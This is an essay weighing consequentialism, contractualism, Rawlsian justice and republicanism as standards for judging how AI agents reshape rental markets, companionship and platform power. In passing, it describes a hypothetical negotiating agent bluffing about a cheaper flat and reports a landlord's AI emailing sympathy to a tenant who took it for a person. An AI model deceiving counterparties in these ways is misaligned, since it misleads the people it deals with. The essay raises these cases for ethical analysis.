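# Moral and political theories for judging the social effects of AI agents, and whether they are adequate

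## What AI agents do in society and what a theory must supply to judge them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without step-by-step supervision. People and companies use agents to search, buy, negotiate and write for them, and some people use them for company. As agents spread, they change how people deal with one another. Moral and political philosophy has standards for judging whether such changes are good, fair or legitimate, but philosophers developed most of them for human beings and human institutions. In 2024 Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued that we do not yet have adequate theories for judging what agents do to society. Some philosophers think the theories are adequate but the evidence is missing. Others would extend the theories, or expect the standards to change.

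### How agents work and where people use them

An AI agent is built around a large language model. Developers train the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in large amounts of text, and then train it further to give helpful answers. The model on its own only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command to a tool, such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result, and chooses the next command. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, links the term "agent" to this ability to act unsupervised, assess the results and continue.

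Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and compared two from companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition describes only a mechanism, in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Only OpenAI's definition includes a person the agent serves, and this difference matters for the question of whom an agent ought to serve. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer not to draw a line between agents and other systems. They list seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and treat each as a matter of degree, so even a robot vacuum cleaner could count as an agent to a small degree.

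For judging social effects, the important feature of AI agents is their freedom to choose how to carry out a task. Chai and Railton illustrate this with a driverless taxi. The passenger gives a destination and the car works out the rest; a passenger who had to specify every turn would have no use for the car. This freedom makes an agent useful, but it also leaves the user with only partial control over what the agent does. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises an Oxford symposium where participants made the related point that rigidly requiring human approval often defeats the purpose of having an agent.

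By late 2026 agents are routine in some kinds of work and barely present in others. Programming is the most common use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter in which programming makes up 58% of agent use, measured in the word fragments that models process. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 92.5% of the deployed agents had humans as their primary users, often specialists who checked the output and made the final decision. Shopping is growing fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, put agent orders around Black Friday at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. But the payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent orders that weekend, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*,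 equal to about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. In housing, the British lettings firm Dwelly told Constantin (2026), in *‘Autonomy is earned’*, that its agents complete 55% of the steps in a tenancy with no human involved.

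### Delegation and mediation

Suppose a tenant looking for a flat tells her AI agent what she can pay, which districts she would live in and when she has to move. The agent searches a listing platform, picks out some flats and bargains over the rent for one of them with the landlord's AI agent. Several other people want the same flat but have no agents, so they read the listings after work and write their own messages.

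This case involves two different things. One is delegation, in which a principal hands a task, and some discretion over it, to an agent. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the tenant or the landlord. The tenant's agent can decide whether to reveal that she must move by the end of the month, and whether to bluff about a cheaper flat across the road. Questions about delegation concern the relationship between her and her agent, namely whether it served her well and whether its bluff counts as hers.

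The other is mediation, which means standing between people, or between a person and the world, and shaping what passes between them. The two agents determine what the tenant and landlord learn about each other. The platform mediates too, because its ranking affects which flats the tenant's agent finds, although she gave the platform no task. The other applicants are also affected, without having delegated anything.

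Delegation can therefore succeed completely while mediation does harm. The tenant gets a good flat at a good price, the landlord fills the vacancy in an hour, and an applicant who would have had a fair chance a year earlier never gets a reply. The agents would score perfectly on a test of whether they do what their principals want. In a post on AI assistants, Google DeepMind (2024) accordingly called for evaluations that cover effects on society as well as the exchange between user and machine.

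The example goes slightly beyond what has been reported. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that landlords already use chatbots to deal with their tenants, and *How AI is changing the apartment search* (Swartz, 2026) describes tools that answer renters' questions, narrow their searches and book viewings. The closest match is *San Francisco Renters Deploy AI Agents in a Desperate Apartment Hunt* (2026), from The San Francisco Focal, a little-known local site. In it, the head of a firm with about 7,500 units says he would be surprised if agents were not already arranging viewings with each other, and another manager describes an application that arrived two minutes after the listing. Both men were guessing that agents were involved, and neither described agents negotiating rent.

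### Lazar's claim

In *Frontier AI ethics*, Lazar claims that the effects of AI agents on society may be plainly bad or may have some good mixed in. In many respects it is too early to tell, he says, because "we are uncertain about the nature of those effects" and because "we lack adequate moral and political theories with which to evaluate them". He makes the same claim in both versions of the paper, but he calls the systems "generative agents" in the one the magazine *Aeon* first published in February 2024 and "language model agents" in the one from October 2024.

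The first reason is that we don't know what effects agents have or will have (empirical uncertainty). The second is that even if we knew the effects, we wouldn't know what standard to judge them by (normative uncertainty). In the flat example, nobody knows whether rents rise or fall when agents do the bargaining. Suppose a good study found that average rents fell by 3%, but that people without agents took two weeks longer to find a home. We still wouldn't know whether this was a change for the better, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

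Few people would dispute the empirical half. Lazar himself, in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rated our ability to predict complex social phenomena as poor, and Simon and colleagues call the evidence on how AI affects democratic life "limited and mixed". Some of this uncertainty should shrink, because researchers can now measure some of what Lazar had to imagine. He was writing mostly about systems that did not exist yet, in three roles: companion, guardian of a person's attention online, and universal intermediary between people and their digital technology.

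The normative half of Lazar's claim is the contested one. He qualifies it with "in many respects", which leaves room for cases that present theories handle well, and he handles one such case himself. He argues that if developers steer a model's users through trade-offs inside it that nobody understands or controls, that power is on its face illegitimate. This confident verdict rests on an idea of legitimacy much older than language models. However, he does not say what would make a theory adequate, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to supply that standard.

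### What an evaluation needs

A full judgement of the flat example would need at least three things. The first is a measure of good and bad effects, to weigh the evenings the tenant saved against the longer search of the person who lost out. The second is a set of rules for permissible conduct, because an agent's bluff might be wrong even if it leaves everybody better off. The third is a test for rightful power. The platform and the firms that supply the agents can change the terms on which thousands of people look for a home, and one can ask what entitles them to do so even when they do it well.

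Fourth, a theory must supply a way to assign responsibility. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) reports a case from North Carolina in which a tenant owed $4,000 in rent. An email from the leasing office accepted 30 November as the payment date, but days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord's side said that its AI agent had written the email and granted the extension by mistake. Knowing that the tenant was harmed is not enough to determine whether the landlord, the agent's maker or anyone else should be held responsible.

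Four families of theory come up again and again in the debate.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act or policy is the one with the best results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures results by the total well-being of everyone affected.

Contractualism starts from what people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together.

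John Rawls's 1971 theory of justice applies more to a society's main institutions than to single acts. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for those institutions if they did not know their own place in society. He answered that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and a rule allowing economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible.

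In political philosophy, republicanism is the view that freedom means not being subject to another's unaccountable power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. Philip Pettit, the view's leading modern defender, calls this ideal non-domination.

These theories focus on different parts of the flat example. A consequentialist would add up the shorter searches, the longer ones and the change in rents. A contractualist would ask whether an applicant without an agent could reasonably reject a rule that lets agents get in first. Someone who follows Rawls would ask what the whole housing market now offers people who cannot afford a good agent. A republican would worry about the platform's power, even if it is used well.

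Roughly, consequentialism provides a way to measure effects, contractualism provides rules of conduct, and Rawls's theory and republicanism provide tests for institutions and power. A consequentialist would object that rules and power should also be judged by their outcomes. None of the four is mainly a theory of who should be held responsible for a harm; for that, philosophers turn to work on blame and to the law. So a gap in one theory does not establish Lazar's claim, which is true only if every available theory, and every sensible combination of them, falls short in some important way.

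### Four complaints against a theory

A theory can be "inadequate" in several ways, and the working division below separates those that call for different remedies. This division is neither Lazar's nor standard in philosophy.

1. The theory is silent: it gives no verdict on the case.
2. The theory conflicts with rival theories, and nothing decides between them.
3. The theory rests on an assumption that no longer holds.
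4. The theory lacks the facts it needs.

Only the first three are faults in theory. We can distinguish them from the fourth by asking whether the difficulty would remain if we knew every relevant fact.

Lazar's clearest example of silence concerns the value of real things over simulated ones. He believes that a simulation of almost anything valuable is worth less than the real thing, admits that he cannot yet fully explain why, and thinks a worked-out theory will become essential. The North Carolina emails show how the question might come up outside friendship. One email told the tenant that the writer was sorry about the hole in her bathroom ceiling. She thought the writer was a person, so the obvious objection is deception. If the email had been clearly labeled as AI-written, it would be harder to say what, if anything, was wrong with the sympathy. But it is easy to call a theory silent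 when it does have an answer. A utilitarian would say that simulated sympathy matters exactly as much as its effects on well-being. Anyone who finds that answer unsatisfying is objecting that the theory gives the wrong verdict, and that objection needs a separate argument.

The imaginary study above can easily produce a conflict between theories. If the gains to tenants with agents outweigh the losses to the rest, a utilitarian will approve of the new market. A contractualist may not, because the people who wait two extra weeks each have an objection that other people's savings do not obviously cancel. More facts would not settle the disagreement. But utilitarians and contractualists have disagreed in this way for as long as both have existed, about vaccines, motorways and much else, so we learn little about agents from the mere fact that they disagree here. The complaint has more force where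 theories that used to agree in practice conflict because of what agents do.

The third complaint is the most interesting of the four because it allows that a theory may have been good until recently. In a March 2024 interview with the AI company Imbue, Lazar said that many moral constraints depend on "the kinds of agents that we are". He suggested that much of morality deals with the fact that people cannot communicate instantly and with perfect transparency, and that it would look very different for beings who could. A simpler example is the rule of first come, first served, which is a tolerable way to let a flat as long as applying takes everyone about the same effort. When one applicant's software answers a listing within two minutes and another applicant is at work, the rule mostly rewards having the software. The original reason for the rule no longer holds, and someone has to decide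 whether to revise the rule or the theory behind it. Often only the rule will need revising, because a general principle of fair opportunity can survive the loss of one of its applications, so we shouldn't assume that a theory has failed whenever a convention based on it does.

The fourth complaint is about missing evidence and does not count against the theory. A utilitarian may be unable to say whether renting through agents is a good thing because nobody has measured what happens to rents and waiting times. A republican may not know whether tenants can in practice switch to another platform. Both need more research. If most of the difficulty in judging agents is of this kind, Lazar is right that it is too early to tell but wrong about the second of his two reasons.

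## The view that existing theories suffice and the facts are missing

People who hold this view believe we already have the standards to judge AI agents and only lack measurements of things like rents, waiting times and wages. Once researchers supply these, they think, we can judge agents as we judge any other change in how people live.

The case for this view starts from the fact that moral and political theories are general. A utilitarian cares about well-being whatever raises or lowers it, and neither Scanlon's test nor Rawls's principles depend on any particular machine. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) argues that choices about AI only make sense as attempts to pursue values such as knowledge, health, justice and security, all of which are much older than computers. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished distributive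 justice, which concerns who gets what, from corrective justice, which concerns putting wrongful losses right. In those terms, the contest for the flat is a question of distributive justice and the mistaken eviction notice in North Carolina is one of corrective justice, though classifying such cases is much easier than deciding them.

Defenders of the view can also point to precedents. Lawyers bargain for their clients, keep their secrets and sometimes bluff, and rich people hire better ones. Brokers stand between buyers and sellers and often know more than either. Corporations own property and make contracts without having bodies or feelings. Newspapers and broadcasters choose what millions of people hear about. In each case societies made new rules, such as legal aid, disclosure of commissions and limits on media ownership. People argued for those rules from existing ideas about fairness,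 harm and power, and did not need a new theory of justice.

Philosophers still dispute whether a corporation itself can deserve blame, but societies found workable rules for corporations while that argument went on. Such rules may be all we need for AI agents too.

Even Lazar accepts part of this view. In *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he writes that relations between a person and a bot so far reduce to relations between people, because some people design or deploy the bot. He adds that generative AI may change this. As long as the reduction holds, a tenant who deals with a landlord's AI agent is really dealing with the landlord and a software company, and there is already plenty of theory about both.

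### AI as normal technology

The best-known account of AI that fits this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, not that it is unimportant. They offer this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. An AI agent can still be a tool in their sense, because a person or company sets its goal.

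If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we have to judge how people and organisations use AI, which is a familiar task. They expect social harms including greater inequality, job losses in particular occupations, concentration of power and mass surveillance. They trace these harms to people and organisations pursuing their own interests, with AI as an amplifier, and compare them to the working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. Existing moral theories already explain what is wrong with each of these, although Narayanan and Kapoor were not trying to show that those theories are adequate.

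Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. If agents spread in the same way, researchers will have time to measure their effects. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to speed up this measurement by paying for research on how people actually use AI and by monitoring its failures.

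*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, corrects readers who took "normal" to mean predictable. It says that the social effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if AI's capabilities stop improving. The spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened by the time the guide was published. The guide also discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would be like in 2026. It describes his predictions about the technology as eerily accurate, but says his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

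This is good evidence that facts are missing, but weaker evidence that theories suffice. Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy advice requires them to choose between established theories, and more research on AI would not settle that choice. They reject cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risks, partly because nobody has well-grounded probabilities for these risks and partly because how people value the outcomes depends on their morals. Instead they want governments to avoid restricting freedom in ways that people could reasonably reject. This principle is close to Scanlon's and to Rawls's later work, and they use it to limit a method that many consequentialists favour.

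The main dispute about their thesis has been over how it treats risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted that AI's effects on jobs have so far been slow, but argued that AI creates dangers that even its developers don't foresee. He thought this could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They prefer investing in resilience, society's capacity to withstand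 and recover from harm, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They admit that this requires competent ordinary policymaking, which the US federal government is not known for.

Much of this disagreement is about facts: how quickly dangerous capabilities spread and whether defenders can keep up with attackers. It also raises an old moral question about how far a government may restrict one person to prevent another's crime. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Americans argued about this in the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict encryption software. Neither side seems to need a new moral theory. But the dispute is about attacks and accidents, so it only indirectly supports the claim that existing theories are adequate for judging agents that search for flats or keep people company.

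The thesis also has stated limits. It does not claim to cover what comes after the world it describes, and according to the guide, it is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively. Anyone who uses the thesis to show that existing theories suffice has to accept the same limits.

### Adding up gains and losses

The best way to test whether the theories cover agents is to apply them to a case where all the facts are known. Suppose 100 people are looking for flats in a city. Sixty use agents and end up £50 a month better off than they would have been in a market without agents. The other 40, who were poorer to begin with, have no agents and end up £60 a month worse off. These invented figures include everything that matters to the applicants, with lost evenings converted into money, but leave out effects on landlords.

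| Group | People | Change per person | Total | Total with losses weighted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With agents | 60 | +£50 | +£3,000 | +£3,000 |
| Without agents | 40 | −£60 | −£2,400 | −£3,600 |
| Everyone | 100 | | +£600 | −£600 |

Welfare economics evaluates policies by their effects on people's welfare. Economists usually measure these effects in money, by what people would pay to get a change or accept in return for putting up with it. In a simple cost-benefit analysis, the gains and losses add up to +£600 a month, so the agents pass the test. The traditional defence of this method is that the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they ever do.

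That result depends on counting each pound equally, whoever gains or loses it. An extra pound usually matters more to a poor person, so some economists give more weight to gains and losses among the poor. If the losses of the 40 count one and a half times, the total becomes −£600 and the agents fail the test. They fail at any weight above 1.25, the point at which the weighted losses equal the £3,000 of gains.

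For a utilitarian, the weight represents a fact about well-being. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which implies that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, 1.5 is the right weight if the applicants with agents have one and a half times the income of those without, and a utilitarian should approve of the agents if that ratio of incomes is below 1.25. So a utilitarian who can't decide between +£600 and −£600 is missing a fact about incomes or about how money affects well-being, as the view predicts.

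Other consequentialists give extra weight to the poor for a moral reason. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, even if it would raise anyone else's well-being by just as much. We can't learn how much more it should matter from a survey of incomes. Two prioritarians could agree on every fact about the rental market and still reach opposite verdicts because one multiplies benefits to the poor by 1.2 and the other by 1.5.

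### Comparing individual complaints

A contractualist compares the burden a principle would place on each individual with the burdens the alternatives would place on others, rather than adding up gains and losses across people. Each applicant without an agent can complain of losing £60 if agents are allowed, and each applicant with one can complain of missing out on £50 if they are banned. The applicants without agents have the larger complaint, and it is stronger still because they are poorer. So the contractualist objects to allowing agents on these terms.

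The number of winners makes no difference to this argument. If 960 people gained £50 instead of 60, the total would rise to £45,600 a month, but the largest individual complaint would still be £60. Many philosophers think this shows that contractualism gives the wrong answer, at least when the stakes are fairly small and the complaints are close in size. Some contractualists let the number of people count when the competing complaints are similar in strength, as £50 and £60 are, so they might allow the agents.

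Contractualists need facts as well. Suppose the same 100 people looked for flats many times, and each had an agent 60% of the time. Each would gain £6 a month on average (0.6 × £50 − 0.4 × £60), and it would be hard for anyone to reject the arrangement. In the example, though, the people without agents lack them because they are poor, so the same people would lose each time. Researchers could follow applicants over several moves to find out whether real rental markets work like this.

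Philosophers already use contractualism to think about AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites *Resource rational contractualism should guide AI alignment*, which Lazar wrote with ten co-authors. That paper is about how AI systems should behave, a narrower question than how to judge their effects on society, so it doesn't contradict his claim. But it suggests that he sees the existing theories as useful starting points.

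### Justice and the worst off

Rawls's theory is harder to apply, because Rawls said little about technology. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, admits that political theory has neglected technology. He notes that Rawls mentions it only three times in *A Theory of Justice*, and that the people who choose principles in Rawls's thought experiment don't know how technologically advanced their society is. Gabriel keeps Rawls's principles but widens what they apply to.

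Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, which is how its main institutions fit together and divide rights and advantages among people. These institutions include the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. Gabriel argues that people and technical systems together make up these institutions, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. He was writing before language-model agents were in use, so his examples are algorithms that affect decisions about bail, loans and welfare payments.

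Gabriel finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of justice to a practice. The first is that regulation is needed to protect what Rawls calls "background justice", because many separate choices, even if each is harmless, would otherwise add up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. The second is that the practice profoundly and pervasively affects people's chances in life.

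A rental market full of agents would plausibly meet both conditions. Each deal between a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent might be fair on its own, yet thousands of them could push people without agents into worse housing year after year. Where people live also affects their work, their children's schools and their safety. AI companions are a less clear case. Gabriel finds the argument for extending the principles to search engines and recommendation systems inconclusive because, although these systems can deeply influence people's beliefs and desires, they may not threaten background justice.

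If the principles do apply, citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which important systems work. A company therefore has to test its system and explain it in non-technical terms, and its private goals are not enough to justify using it. The list of basic liberties can grow as technology changes, and Gabriel suggests that it may now need to include a right to privacy. Opportunities must also be open to people in fact as well as on paper, and the system must make the worst off as well off as possible compared with alternative designs. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) points out that in Rawls's theory a society must satisfy the principles of liberty and opportunity before the one about the worst off, and that attempts to build the theory into software have overlooked this.

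So a Rawlsian can't tell from the £60 loss alone whether the agents are unjust. She asks how the poorest group fares under the whole set of institutions, including taxes, wages and housing support. If cheaper letting led developers to build more homes, or if the government taxed the gains from agents and spent the money on social housing, the poorest might be better off overall. If nothing made up for their loss, she would object. Gabriel is stricter, because he thinks that once a technology is part of an important social practice, it is unjust if it leaves the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. He also thinks taxing the winners afterwards isn't enough, because better design can prevent some inequalities, including inequalities in self-respect that money doesn't repair. For example, giving an applicant her £60 back probably wouldn't make up for never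 getting a reply from a landlord.

There are two reasons to be careful with this approach. First, Rawls designed his principles for a whole society. *Measuring justice in machine learning* discusses an attempt to apply one of them to a messaging app, and concludes that the attempt's failure showed only that the theory had been misapplied. The principles may be just as unsuitable for judging a single rental agent. Second, his principles give little guidance on individual conduct, an objection that *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) notes Rawls's contemporaries also raised. We would need Scanlon's theory, or ordinary morality, to judge whether the tenant's agent may bluff about a cheaper flat across the road.

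### Is this disagreement any different?

Each theory has implications for the flats, so the charge that the theories offer no guidance fails in this case. But their implications conflict even when we know every number in the table. The strongest form of the view, that only facts are missing, is therefore false.

But that doesn't help Lazar much, because the disagreement doesn't depend on AI. If the same figures applied to a new road that helped 60 commuters and harmed 40 poorer residents, each theory would give the same verdict as it did for the flats, and governments make decisions about roads despite such disagreements.

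The disagreement also gets smaller when there are more options. If each of the 60 winners paid £40 a month into a fund, it would collect £2,400, enough to repay the other 40 in full, and each winner would still be £10 ahead. The cost-benefit analyst would approve, and the contractualist would have no loser's objection to raise. A Rawlsian might still want the remaining £600 to go to the poorer group, and Gabriel might still want a fairer design, but they would all prefer this to agents without compensation. The fund would be hard to run, since someone would have to work out who had lost a flat because of another person's agent.

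A better objection is that the example is too easy. It assumes that we know whose gains and losses count, that people's interests stay the same while agents serve them, and that all that matters is how people fare. These assumptions are reasonable for flats but doubtful for an AI companion. Suppose a lonely man would pay £50 a month for his companion, but wouldn't have wanted it before he started using it. Before entering +£50 in the table, we have to decide whether his new preference is a good measure of his interests and whether simulated friendship is worth what he thinks it is. The same theories may well have answers to these questions, but their success with flats gives us no reason to think so.

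Lazar's lecture suggests another difficulty by citing Rawls's claim that we cannot choose principles of justice for a society without understanding how it works. Rawls lets the people choosing his principles know general facts about economics and psychology, but nothing particular about their own society. If agents changed those general facts, for example by making bargaining almost free, the missing evidence could affect which principles we ought to choose as well as how we apply them. Missing facts and missing theory would then be harder to separate than the view assumes. But that is a reason to collect the facts first, as the view recommends.

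### Does ethics need rebuilding?

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, draws a much more radical conclusion from the disagreement between theories, arguing that ethics as it stands can't guide AI at all. She asks how people can put values into machines if they have no consistent theory of those values themselves. Her example is a rescue robot that can save either a large group or a small one, and that can't be programmed to satisfy both consequentialists and deontologists. A consequentialist would program it to save more lives. A deontologist, who holds that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, may say that every person has an equal right to a chance of rescue, so the robot shouldn't decide by numbers.

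Spiegel supports this with a survey of attempts to write ethics in formal languages. Some researchers use logics of obligation and permission, which she associates with deontology. Others use logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion, which she associates with virtue ethics, the theory that starts from good character. A third group models the consequences of actions, as a consequentialist would. She argues that each approach on its own leaves too much unresolved, and that combining them produces contradictions. She blames the underlying theories more than the formal languages, and calls for a new "science of normativity".

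One reply is that this indeterminacy is old and rarely stops anyone from judging. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone with enough of a drug to save either one person or five others could fairly toss a coin. Philosophers have debated the case ever since, but their disagreement hasn't stopped rescue services from working. The theories are also less far apart than Spiegel suggests. They agree about most cases, which makes their disagreements more noticeable. Scanlon argued that even a contractualist should save the larger group, because a principle that ignored the extra people would treat their presence as making no difference. And hardly any theory would allow the robot to leave everyone to die, or to choose whom to save by race.

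Spiegel's argument also assumes that developers have to program machines with explicit rules and principles. That was natural for older robots, but it is less true of agents built on language models. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar describes asking ChatGPT to act as an assistance robot outside a supermarket, where a woman with several shopping bags was reaching for a small child's hand. It offered to carry the bags rather than hold the child's hand, so as not to make either of them uncomfortable, and it recognised that it should respect the woman's wishes if she refused help. Lazar argues that developers can tell such agents to pursue their goals only when the downsides are reasonable and to check with a person when unsure, much as we instruct human assistants. The anecdote shows that an agent can make some sensible moral judgments without being given a complete, consistent theory of ethics,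 though one example doesn't show that agents will do so reliably.

Programming an agent is a different task from judging its effects, so a theory can be too vague to turn into code and still be clear enough for us to conclude that the 40 poorer applicants have a serious complaint.

These replies leave part of Spiegel's worry unanswered. When a thousand human letting agents face a hard choice between applicants, they resolve it in different ways, so no single answer to the moral question affects everyone. If one company's AI agent handles the same thousand lettings, its default settings may resolve the question the same way every time, and an applicant rejected by one landlord would be rejected by all of them. A mistaken answer then does more harm, and it matters more who chooses the answer, even though the moral disagreement is no deeper than before.

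## The view that political philosophy must be extended to those who control the agents

If one company's default settings decide a thousand lettings, applicants can ask what entitles the company to decide, as well as whether it decided well. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar argues that political philosophers have asked the question of entitlement mostly about states, and that they now need to ask it about whoever builds and runs the systems through which people deal with one another. He gave it as a lecture at Stanford in 2023 and published it in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2025.

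### Power over, between and through

Lazar uses the term "algorithmic intermediary" for a computing system that connects people and actively shapes how they can deal with one another. Examples include search engines, dating apps, online marketplaces, chatbots and the software that monitors warehouse workers for their managers. A program that advises a judge on bail doesn't count, because nobody communicates through it. Lazar calls the whole network of relations that run through such systems the "Algorithmic City". It extends into the physical world, since a tenant who finds a flat through a platform moves into a real building.

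He argues that these systems partly constitute the relations they carry. If a tenant and a landlord deal with each other only through a platform, they can do only what it allows. For example, they can't haggle if it has no way to make a counter-offer. The platform's designers decide what it allows before the tenant and landlord start using it, and can change this while the two are still talking.

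Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Intermediaries give their makers power over users. A platform can push a landlord's flats down the ranking, or ban a tenant, cutting her off from most of the landlords in the city. Intermediaries also alter the power users have over each other, for instance when landlords can screen hundreds of applicants at once but applicants can't find out anything about landlords. Lazar thinks many of the harms people blame on "the algorithm" are committed by other users, whom the system enables to deceive or harass people. Finally, power exercised through intermediaries reshapes society. If enough lettings go through agents, landlords may stop holding viewings, and applying without software may stop being a realistic option.

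Intermediaries have always had some of this power. Lazar's example is Iago in *Othello*, who destroys a marriage by controlling what the husband believes about his wife. But Iago could influence only a few people at a time. Laws and languages shape the dealings of millions, but no single person can change them at will. Algorithmic intermediaries can also affect millions, and one person can change them, as when Mark Zuckerberg decided to alter what Facebook's News Feed showed its users. Lazar sees this as an advantage for political philosophers, because critics of social structures have always struggled to say who should fix them, and the people who control algorithmic intermediaries are able to fix them.

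Lazar thinks that training a language model to refuse harmful requests is really aimed at controlling users, who lose the option of getting certain kinds of help, although AI companies describe it as a way of controlling the model. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its model Claude drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It did not rank its principles, so the model had to work out how to weigh them. Lazar concludes that both the company and the model exercise some power over users, although he doesn't think this makes the model morally responsible.

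### What, how and who

Lazar doesn't want to abolish this power, because people gain too much from intermediaries to give them up and somebody has to stop users from cheating and harassing one another. He calls this work governing, meaning settling, applying and enforcing the norms of a community or institution. Anyone who governs has to answer three questions: what they use the power for, how they use it, and what entitles them to it.

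In his view, cost-benefit analysis answers only the first of these. Suppose the platform redesigns its agents so that the 60 applicants with agents still gain £50 a month and the other 40 lose nothing. On the figures alone, nobody has a complaint. But if the platform's chief executive made the change alone and could reverse it tomorrow, Lazar would object on the basis of three values. The applicants still run the risk of wrongful interference, so they lack full negative liberty. They stand below the executive in a hierarchy, which violates relational equality, the ideal of living together as moral equals. And they have no say over the terms they must all live by, so they lack collective self-determination. In an emergency, the benefits might outweigh these objections. Otherwise, he argues, the benefits are not enough to justify the arrangement if the company could remove the objections at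 a reasonable cost.

A consequentialist can answer part of this argument. A thorough analysis of consequences would include the risk that the executive will reverse the change and any resentment the applicants feel. Lazar has to say that equality and self-determination matter apart from their effects on how well people's lives go. Many philosophers agree with him, but AI agents don't help to settle this old dispute.

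Lazar's best example of the difference between the "how" and "who" questions is the Facebook Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about what users may post. He grants that the Board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it lacks authority, meaning the right to govern, because it exists only through Facebook's unilateral decision. In his view, authority must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. A letting platform could therefore appoint a scrupulously fair panel to hear complaints about its agents and still fail his third test. He doesn't explain how users spread across a hundred countries could authorise anyone, and he admits that this is a deep problem for his position.

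### Pre-Emptopolis

The leading theories of authority are about law. A. John Simmons asked whether citizens have a duty to obey the law. Joseph Raz argued that a law has authority when people act on their reasons more reliably by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Rawls held that a state may coerce its citizens only under a constitution whose essentials they cannot reasonably reject. All three had in mind a state that issues commands and punishes people who disobey.

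Lazar tests these theories with an imaginary place called Pre-Emptopolis. Most of its inhabitants spend most of their time in a virtual world whose designers have removed every option that would break their rules. Nobody can hit anyone or steal virtual property, and software blocks forbidden messages before they arrive. Meta has done this on a small scale in its own virtual world, where it made groping impossible instead of just forbidding it, by stopping one user's avatar from coming too close to another's.

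Pre-Emptopolis needs no laws or punishments, and nobody in it can disobey, so a theory about the duty to obey the law doesn't apply there. Yet the inhabitants can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which actions are possible. Lazar concludes that authority is the right to govern, whatever the means, and not just the right to coerce people or make laws for them. The governed have a matching duty not to resist or interfere with rightful government, though they remain free to resist a particular rule.

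This is the third of the four complaints one can make against a theory, that it rests on an assumption which no longer always holds. Here the assumption is that people can disobey. I think the complaint succeeds as an argument against defining authority by obedience, but the theory needs only a fairly small change. If we replace "coerce" with "govern" in Rawls's principle, it applies to Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers would need a constitution that the inhabitants couldn't reasonably reject.

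Even a small correction to existing theory matters for AI agents, because they rarely influence people by giving orders. If an agent leaves a flat off a tenant's list, she never learns that it exists, though the agent hasn't forbidden her to rent it.

### Procedures without laws

Lazar treats the "how" question in the same way, by looking for the values behind familiar legal procedures, and finds five. People should have some part in writing the rules that govern them. They should be able to see how rulers apply the rules, and rulers should apply them consistently and answer for misconduct. People should also have a reasonable chance to resist when everything else fails.

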